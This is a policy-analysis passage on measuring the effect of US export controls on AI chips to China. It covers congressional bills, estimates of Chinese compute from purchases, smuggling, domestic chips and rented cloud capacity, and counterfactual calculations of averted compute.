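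The opposite mistake is to count every chip that a company asked for and did not get. Hindustan Times reports that chip companies sought to sell 3.4 million chips to China over those six months, of which BIS approved about a quarter. The other 2.5 million should not all be counted as averted, because BIS may not have decided on some of the requests, and Nvidia and AMD may both have applied to supply the same customer. Approvals of 75,000 chips also recur for companies as different as Alibaba, the social media company ByteDance and the ride-hailing company DiDi. It seems unlikely that they all planned data centres of the same size, so the figure probably reflects a limit on each order.

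BIS draws on licensing and enforcement statistics, shipment records, talks with other governments and industry, trade databases, market research, think tank reports and news articles. It also lists Defense Production Act surveys, which American companies must answer. The surveys may be the most useful source on stopped projects, because BIS could ask Nvidia or a server maker which Chinese customers cancelled orders, when, and what they had planned to build.

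Coyne is cautious about what trade data can prove. The slides show Chinese imports of chips and servers through Southeast Asia, but the clearest warning is about a control on cooling systems for quantum computers. After companies had to comply with it in November 2024, exports to China in the nearest trade category fell by 31.8%. That category covers parts of refrigerators and freezers in general, and Coyne said it was too early to assess the control.

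### What Congress has asked for

In January 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked GAO to study how effective the 2022 and 2023 rules were in preventing China from acquiring advanced chips or developing the capacity to make them. Their letter, published by Senator Romney's office (2024), listed five things to analyse: how BIS had implemented the rules, how well US agencies cooperated, how much allies helped to stop diversion, what controls allies had of their own, and whether companies had trouble complying. All five concern how governments and companies carry out the rules, so GAO could have analysed them without finding out how many chips China had.

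GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2024) covered only the administration of the rules. It described how BIS wrote them and identified ten kinds of compliance problem, such as unclear rules and lost business, from 145 public comments and interviews with four semiconductor companies, two industry associations and a lawyer. GAO did not answer the senators' main question, writing that it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". According to the report's summary, GAO promised two further reports, on enforcement and on BIS's resources.

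A bill now before Congress asks for more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8287, would give the State Department's intelligence chief 360 days to report on every US control on chips and chipmaking tools bound for China, working with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence. For each control, the report would have to state its original purpose and analyse its effect on:

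- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
- its ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips
- its chip industry's revenue and global market share
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and the use of its models
- American companies' revenue and market share, and who gained any sales they lost
- long-term US technology leadership.

The report would have to say whether each control has been effective and still is, and whether similar products from elsewhere have undermined it. It would also name the most successful controls and any that failed to constrain China while disproportionately harming American industry. The State Department would publish it, with a classified annex if needed.

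This covers nearly all of the five aims and ties the verdict to the purpose stated when BIS imposed the control. But the bill does not specify how to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and judging each control separately can miscount the projects averted. Suppose a Chinese company would buy Nvidia chips if it could, and Huawei chips if it could not. The chip rule blocks Nvidia, and the rule on chipmaking tools keeps Huawei from making enough, so the company drops its data centre. Lifting either rule would have saved the project. An analyst who removes one rule at a time would credit each with averting a project, counting two when only one was dropped. An analyst who starts from a world without controls and adds each rule on its own would credit neither.

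The bill also presupposes part of the answer. Its opening section states that the controls are critical to national security and have already affected China's military modernisation, chip industry and AI development. A separate bill introduced on the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department set a new standard each year for chip sales to certain countries. Evaluators would then at least have a limit that officials had set beforehand.

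H.R. 8287 has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Arizona Democrat Greg Stanton, offered the same requirement as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not list the amendment under his name among the floor amendments, so it probably never reached a House floor vote.

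Congress may tighten the controls before anyone carries out such a study. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills, not including H.R. 8287, into the final defence package. If those three bills become law, an evaluator who starts work in 2027 will have to separate their effects from those of the November 2026 rule, which will have been in force for only a few months.

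## Measuring the computing power that China still obtains

Whichever aim an evaluator chooses, the first step is to estimate how much compute Chinese companies have now. Nobody publishes that number, so analysts estimate how much arrives by each route and add up the results, relying on company accounts, court documents, news reports and a good deal of guesswork.

### A count by route

In April 2026 the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented. His results, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, add up to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

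| Route | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal purchases can be estimated most reliably, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings reveal much of what they sell to China. The H20 makes up nearly half of the computing power China bought legally. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each equivalent to only 0.15 of an H100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100s that China bought before October 2022, since Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and the Chinese share is a guess.

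Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips Chinese firms have shipped. Converting those counts into H100 equivalents (H100e) is harder, and Zakaria is unsure whether the chips reach their advertised speeds.

For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for each uncertain input, calculated the total, repeated this 200,000 times and reported the median and spread of the results. Such results are only as reliable as the ranges the analyst chooses for the inputs. His median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. He then raised the lower limit,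 and the median rose to 312,000.

Remote access is the largest route and the least certain. Zakaria listed the data centres that Chinese companies reportedly rent, chiefly a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. He estimated a range of sizes for each and applied a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. He also asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

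The range for the total almost exactly matches the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. That is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because some would cancel out. Some errors are probably correlated, since lax enforcement would increase both smuggling and renting. Others offset each other. For example, if a Malaysian data centre secretly sends its servers to China, the chips move from remote access to smuggling and the total stays the same, unless the analyst counts them under both.

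Zakaria left out unconfirmed H200 and MI325X orders and made no deduction for chips that have burnt out. He also didn't count gaming and workstation cards, though Chinese companies bought more than a million of them from Nvidia in 2026 to cover their shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A large number of the H200s that Beijing has kept out are said to be sitting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. They would appear in a count of exports but not in a count of working chips.

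### Estimating the total from demand

A day later, in a second article with the same title, ChinaTalk published an estimate that started from the other end. Nick Corvino asked how much compute China's AI services and laboratories would need. The two analysts did not compare results until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has three steps:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. This covers chatbots, business customers, recommendation software, video generation and surveillance. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000.
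2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised the figure by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories under-report, and scaled up to the number of laboratories and runs. A training cluster does about 2,336 hours of useful work a year, so China needs another 128,000.
3. That makes about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is 2.8 million.

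The last step accounts for four-fifths of the total, and Corvino took its percentage from conversations and common estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The step also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that wait between requests or between training runs. On average, 237,000 H100e are running for users and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). If those 271,000 are a fifth of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

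The agreement between the two articles is therefore only weak evidence that their estimates are right. In both, the top of the range is nearly three times the bottom, and two estimates that uncertain can easily agree by chance. Corvino himself says both may be wrong in ways that cancel out. His work is more useful as a rough lower bound, because China could hardly run its publicly visible services on much less than half a million H100e.

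Other totals are hard to compare because their units are ambiguous. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, which implies about 1,370 exaflops in 2025. The 2025 figure equals about 1.4 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 1.36 million that Zakaria counts for legal and domestic chips together, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

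Customs records give China's share of AI compute instead of a total. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself. Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China is about 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The two shares agree partly because Zakaria also relied on Epoch AI's sales data.

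### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The range for smuggling is the widest of the four relative to its size, with a high end seven times the low end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to narrow it by measuring the trade at two points: diversion, when chips leave a lawful supply chain, and resale, when they reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

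To estimate diversion, the researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of it: Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The Megaspeed estimate counts the other 50,000 chips, which could be in China, though nobody has proved that they are.

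Epoch AI then adjusted the list in both directions. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some chips may never have arrived, so it assumed that reports are about 80% accurate. It also set separate ranges for the two big cases: $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers for Super Micro, and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. Taking the middle of each range cuts the list to about 153,000 H100e.

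The upward adjustment for undetected smuggling is much larger. Epoch AI assumed that 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the same article gives 10% to 60%). No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Dividing 153,000 by 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

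The total number of smuggled chips depends on the detection rate. If investigators have found 200,000, for example, the total is 200,000 divided by that rate.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Never found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 25% | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 80% | 250,000 | 50,000 |

All three rows use the same evidence. If the chips were all H100s, a rate of 10% would mean that China had smuggled more compute than it bought legally and made itself combined. A rate of 80% would mean that it had smuggled less than a fifth of that combined amount.

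Epoch AI estimated resale with a method adapted from CNAS, multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers while the US was blocking the H20, because the Financial Times had reported one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. It also assumed that vendors handle about 82% of the trade and that companies arrange the rest themselves.

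For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips, and the whole trade would come to about 146,000. Epoch AI's simulation of both years gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate, which gives more weight to diversion, is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the low end is right, smuggling is a secondary source of compute in China, and most of it has already led to an indictment or an investigation. If the high end is right, smuggling supplies most of the compute inside China.

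The bottom of the blended range is higher than that of either estimate because averaging random draws from the two evens out the extremes. The extra precision is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they may not be. Five of the cases appear on both lists, and the Financial Times may have seen some of the Super Micro servers on sale in China.

Epoch AI compares its figure with ChinaTalk's 452,000 and the CNAS estimate for 2024, and notes that each falls within the others' ranges. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS and Epoch AI's resale method borrows from it. The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Zakaria treated each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as an H100, but Epoch AI converts that estimate to about 103,000 H100e because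 it includes many older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, which raises its total to 480,000 H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 312,000.

More cases have come to light since April. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Aivres, the US arm of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur, had shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell servers. According to ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026), the servers went to Southeast Asia first and then to China. Adding them to Epoch AI's list could count some of them twice, because Aivres was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

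The other extreme is to count only what documents prove. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips in university contracts over about six months. The group says this almost certainly understates the trade. The count is a reliable minimum, but it is too low to show whether the controls work or have collapsed.

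### When two countries' trade records disagree

Customs data can reveal smuggling before anyone is prosecuted. A shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

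Smuggling would explain the gap well. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese importers have little reason to lie on customs forms, while smugglers shipping from Malaysia have strong reason to. At the value per H100e in the Super Micro case, $3 billion of servers would be about 170,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling. Adding the two figures could count some chips twice, because Epoch AI's list may already include them.

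Several innocent causes could produce a gap too:

- **Third ports.** Importers usually record where a product was made, while exporters record where they are sending it. A server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore can appear in China as a Malaysian import and in Malaysia as an export to Singapore.
- **Classification.** One customs office may file a machine as a server and the other may file it as parts.
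- **Value and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These differences are usually too small to explain a sixfold gap.

Even a real gap may not consist of restricted chips, because servers containing H20s were legal until April 2025 and the customs category also covers machines without AI chips.

An evaluator could check the third-port explanation by counting Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong along with those to China. They could also compare the two countries' records for laptops, which nobody needs to smuggle. If Chinese and Malaysian records disagree just as badly about laptops, the server gap is weak evidence of chip smuggling. If the laptop figures match and the server gap opened only after the controls began, smuggling becomes a much better explanation.

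The charts Coyne presented for BIS cover only Chinese imports. Imports from Malaysia in the category that includes AI servers rose twelvefold, from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024. Imports from Vietnam in the category that includes graphics chips nearly doubled, from $334 million to $658 million. Comparisons between single months are noisy. Coyne also notes that manufacturers had been expanding production in Vietnam and Malaysia, which would increase ordinary trade too.

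Malaysia also uses servers itself. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan shipped $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. That is about half the value of all the server imports from Malaysia that China recorded in two years. Many of the machines Taiwan shipped probably stayed in Malaysian data centres, some of which rent to Chinese companies. Customs records also miss any chips that smugglers mislabel at both borders or carry across in a suitcase, so the gap could overstate or understate smuggling.

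### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Hindustan Times reports that the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) gives the shares as 24% and 22%. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute expects China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and the part from remote access to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. The forecast assumes that trends from before the November rule continue.

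Other estimates of the remote share run from a fifth to more than a third.

| Estimate | Remote access (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about 20% |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | not given | not given | about 30% |

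The last row comes from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, as cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In the other three rows, the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent hardly changes, and the remote share falls mainly because the total grows. Chinese companies added many chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic supply could reach 3.5 million chips this year, including about a million made overseas. That total is more than all the domestic chips in Zakaria's April count. The fall in the remote share from 36% to 20% therefore does not by itself show that Chinese companies are renting less.

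The April figure may also have been too high. ChinaTalk found that sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million in November, they may have had only about 500,000 at the start of the year. Zakaria may have counted clusters that were still under construction.

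*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound adds up what Chinese companies reportedly rent. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that rent nothing out, and what American AI laboratories have reserved. The remainder is the total that anyone could rent, and King thinks the true figure is close to the lower bound. But nobody outside the cloud companies can rule out a higher figure within the range.

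Individual contracts are easier to find. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips amount to about 34,000 H100e, or 3% of Zakaria's estimate for remote access.

Chinese companies appear to be training large models on chips they rent abroad. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. In April Zakaria thought that delays over long distances probably prevented such training, but the chips in one Malaysian building are close to each other, and their distance from Beijing matters little while they train. By November, ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as about a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models.

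The computing power that China gets from smuggling also depends on which chips are smuggled. Earlier in 2026, the Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American chip output this year, or 276,000 chips (Expansión, *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd*, 2026). That would be 276,000 H100e if the chips are H200s, or about 940,000 H100e if they are B300s.

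The measured size of the American lead also depends on the definition. King estimates that China owns less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a more than twentyfold American lead. ServerNews cites a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, and puts the gap at about sixfold before any further tightening of controls. An evaluator who used the twentyfold figure for one year and the sixfold figure for the next would wrongly report that the American lead had collapsed.

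### Why more seizures can mean two opposite things

Most evidence of smuggling comes from people who got caught, so the number of chips that investigators find can rise because smuggling grows or because they detect a larger share of it. For example, if they find 40,000 chips in one year and 80,000 in the next, smuggling may have doubled, or the detection rate may have.

| | Chips smuggled | Detection rate | Chips found |
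|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| Second year, if smuggling doubles | 800,000 | 10% | 80,000 |
| Second year, if detection improves | 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
| Second year, if better detection also scares smugglers off | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 |

Critics can cite the 80,000 figure as proof that the controls leak, and officials can cite it as proof that enforcement works, but both would need to know the detection rate to support their claims.

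That rate is likely to change soon. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to 정. If Congress approves the budget, there will be 65 by the end of 2027. Seizures should then rise even if smuggling stays the same.

Officials can also lower the count by choosing not to pursue a case. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. After the scandal broke, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. A count of official actions would show a quiet period followed by a burst, although the suspected diversion had been going on for years.

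Dates cause a similar problem because cases often become public long after the chips move. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants in 2026 over shipments that mostly took place earlier, and BIS had stopped sales to the intermediary long before the public heard about it. Cases therefore belong in the year the chips moved, and the most recent years will appear to have less smuggling than they did because some of their cases are not yet public.

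A better approach is for officers to inspect a random sample of, say, 100 foreign data centres and check whether the chips they imported are still there. If eight had chips missing, the share of all such data centres with missing chips would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. That range is wide, but the estimate doesn't depend on tips, journalists or which cases a department finds convenient. The inspections would miss shell companies that never had a data centre.

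Prices are a separate clue, since buyers pay a premium when restricted chips are scarce. But the premium can rise either because fewer chips get through or because more companies want them.

### How the controls change what people disclose

A Chinese company that discloses which chips it uses now gives American officials leads to investigate. Corvino thinks Chinese laboratories have strong reasons to understate their compute, both to avoid this scrutiny and to make their engineering look more efficient. His 50% allowance for under-reporting is a guess, and because it is fixed, it cannot show whether under-reporting is getting worse.

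Some records have been surprisingly open about restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes investment documents, tenders and filings, which Bloomberg reviewed in 2025, that named the restricted chips operators in western China intended to install. About 80,500 of the chips were planned for a single state-owned data centre in Xinjiang. The documents show what the operators planned, but not whether the chips were delivered. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese operators tend not to disclose the specifications or performance of clusters they have built. The publicity also gives operators an obvious reason to leave chip names out of future documents.

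Surveys of large machines may also miss those that their owners keep secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the United States has about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. China's share could be low partly because Chinese owners disclose less about their machines.

If Chinese companies become more secretive, their computing power can appear to shrink while it is growing. Suppose they have 1 million H100e in data centres and disclose 80% of it, so analysts can see 800,000. A year later they have 1.2 million but disclose only half, so analysts can see 600,000. The visible total has fallen by 25% while the real total has grown by 20%. Someone comparing the two visible totals would conclude that the controls had reduced China's computing power, when their only effect had been to make companies disclose less.

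The November 2026 rule could make recorded remote access rise in 2027 even if Chinese companies rent less computing power. Until now, foreign data centres have had little reason to report their Chinese customers. Under the rule, BIS may treat a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as a possible violator, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. Customers who want to stay hidden may move to intermediaries, which would lower the recorded figure. Before comparing 2027 with 2026, an evaluator would have to recount 2026 using the new customer records, for example by requiring each licence applicant to state how much it rented to Chinese customers before the rule took effect.

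## Estimating what would have been built without the controls

To learn what the controls changed, an evaluator needs two numbers. One is the compute that China has, and the other is the compute it would have had without the controls. The effect is the difference between them:

averted compute = (China's share of world compute without controls × world total) − China's compute now

Analysts can try to measure the world's total compute and China's current compute. They have to assume the share China would have had without the controls, because nobody can observe it.

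### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, because both of its shares are guesses. It uses Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100e worldwide and ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million across China's four routes to compute. About 1 million of that total is remote access.

| Assumed share without controls | China would have had | Averted, if rented chips count as China's | Averted, if they do not |
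|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0 million | 0.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 30% | 6.0 million | 3.2 million | 4.2 million |

If rented chips are counted, doubling the assumed share makes the estimated effect 16 times larger. Each percentage point adds 200,000 H100e to the estimated effect, which falls to zero at a share of 14%. Below 14%, the calculation implies that China has more compute than it would have had without the controls.

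Errors in measuring China's compute matter less, but they can still change the conclusion. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. If China's share without the controls would have been 30%, the controls have averted 1.2 million to 4.2 million H100e. If it would have been 15%, China could have anywhere from 1.2 million fewer to 1.8 million more than it would have had without the controls.

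The choice between the last two columns depends on what the share covers. If it covers chips inside China, the evaluator should subtract only those chips. If it covers all the chips that Chinese companies use, the evaluator should include rented chips on both sides of the subtraction.

The estimate also depends on the date, because most of the world's AI chips are very new. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecasts that American companies will make 26.1 million H100e in 2026. Adding them gives a world total of roughly 46 million by the end of the year. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 4.6 million by then. If China would have had 15% of the world total without the controls, the controls would have averted 2.3 million H100e. At 30%, they would have averted 9.2 million.

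### Where the assumed share comes from

**Past purchases** are the usual starting point. China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and IFP uses that share as a cautious guess at what China would buy if sales reopened. Applying it to 20 million H100e gives an estimate of 2.4 million averted by the controls. But Nvidia is only part of the market, and Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them. IFP calculates that 26% of Nvidia's revenue equals 16% of the revenue of all American AI chip companies, which would lower the estimate to 0.4 million. That is probably too low, because it leaves out Chinese chips and whatever Chinese companies would have rented from Google or Amazon.

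Estimating the controls' effect from the fall in China's share of chip sales assumes that this share would have stayed the same during a boom that began after the controls did. According to Fortune (2024), China fell from as much as 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to a "mid-single-digit percentage" after the October 2023 rule. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* puts total data-centre revenue for the same quarter 409% higher than a year earlier. If China had accounted for $25 of every $100 before, 5% of the new total of $509 is also about $25, so its spending stayed flat while other customers spent far more. The controls therefore averted four-fifths of the purchases China would otherwise have made if its share would have held, but none if its spending would have stayed flat anyway.

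Neither assumption is very plausible, because Chinese internet companies wanted chatbots too and American cloud companies were raising their budgets unusually fast. Purchases just before a rule can also be misleadingly high. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes Chinese chipmakers buying foreign tools early because they expected new restrictions. In July 2024 the head of the Dutch toolmaker ASML said these customers would probably buy less soon because they had struggled to "digest" what they already had.

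With **investment budgets**, the evaluator doesn't need to assume a share, and instead estimates what Chinese companies would have spent on chips and divides by the price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for the company that year, growing by 50% a year, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). IFP projected $154.7 billion of computing revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business in roughly the same year. Huang's figure would have been 24% of sales if it came on top of that, or 32% if it replaced other orders. At Nvidia's average prices, $50 billion would have bought about 2.8 million H100e in one year, which is as much as ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have accumulated in total.

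Huang was lobbying to reopen the market, so he had a reason to make it sound large. Orders provide a second estimate of demand. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, which would cost about $54 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each. But buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need.

The controls may also have changed the budgets. AI Frontiers suggests that they signalled to Chinese leaders that data centres were important, and that state-owned companies then bought chips for political reasons, though it calls the evidence for this weak. If this happened, part of the spending that looks like suppressed demand would not have existed without the controls.

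**Comparable countries** are the hardest to find. Economists often build a weighted mix of countries that resembled the one under study before a policy began, then assume that both would have continued in parallel without the policy. Only a mix dominated by the United States, where the chip designers and the largest buyers are, would contain companies like ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The controls have also affected the comparison countries. Malaysia's chip imports rose partly because Chinese firms rent chips there, so comparing China with Malaysia would overstate how much the controls held China back.

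Comparing industries has the same weakness. CSIS notes that China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid progress in electric cars without US export controls. But it warns against inferring that China would have done the same in chipmaking tools without the controls, because the tools are far more complex than solar equipment and the controls are only one of many differences between the industries.

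### What happened when the rules changed

Rule changes offer a partial experiment because the buyers stay the same. According to IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it. In 2024 China reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally. By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion.

The amount buyers spent on the weaker H20 is a reasonable lower limit on what they would have spent on a better chip. The 1.3 million H20s amount to about 195,000 H100e. At $27,000 each, the same $16 billion would have bought almost 600,000 H200s, so the controls reduced the arithmetic capacity these buyers got for their money by about two-thirds. The loss was smaller for running finished models, and there may have been none, because IFP rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at that job.

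The H20 ban began on 9 April 2025. For that quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the ban and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in the next quarter. The two losses total $10.5 billion, or about 850,000 chips (130,000 H100e) at the price of the big order. This is one of the few estimates of averted purchases based on a company's own order book.

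The estimate may still be too high. Nvidia was selling about $64 million of H20s a day before the ban, but the $2.5 billion it could not ship in the last 18 days of the quarter works out to about $139 million a day. Demand may have surged after DeepSeek's success, but customers may also have been stockpiling ahead of a ban. In that case, some of the sales the ban stopped were purchases that customers had only brought forward.

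The ban stopped sales of the H20, but some buyers probably turned to Huawei, smugglers or rented chips instead. The drop in Nvidia's revenue is not enough to determine how many did, or what happened to the buyers' projects.

Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover after BIS began granting licences in August 2025, which suggests that Washington's ban was not the only obstacle. In its results that month, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sold $50 million that quarter, according to TrendForce.

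### Why Beijing's limits spoil the comparison

Sales failed to recover partly because China had imposed its own limits. By October 2025, regulators had barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. Several Chinese companies that had begun testing the RTX Pro 6000D stopped.

The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of them, but about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Beijing wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers.

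| Nvidia's quarter | US rule | Chinese limits | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | H20 legal until 9 April | None reported | $4.6 billion (H20) |
| May–July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | None reported | None (H20) |
| August–October 2025 | H20 licences granted | Regulators bar purchases | $50 million (H20) |
| August–October 2026 | H200 licences granted | Approval for each import | $2.4 billion (all licensed Hopper chips) |

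The first two rows show that the US ban mattered. The second and third rows alone would not show this, because sales barely changed after the ban was lifted. The last row also includes other chips from the H200's generation (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia then stopped these shipments without giving a reason. Sales in the next quarter will probably be zero, and that figure won't be enough to tell which government, if either, is responsible.

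When both governments set a limit, only the lower one has any effect. Suppose that Chinese companies want two million H200s, Washington licenses 900,000 and Beijing admits 200,000. These are close to the reported figures. China gets 200,000 chips, and the effect of the US limit depends on how Beijing would behave without it:

- If Beijing would admit 200,000 anyway, the US limit averts nothing.
- If Beijing had no limit in either case, the US limit would avert 1.1 million.
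- If Beijing imposed its limit only because of the American controls, the two limits together avert 1.8 million, and all of it counts as an effect of the controls.

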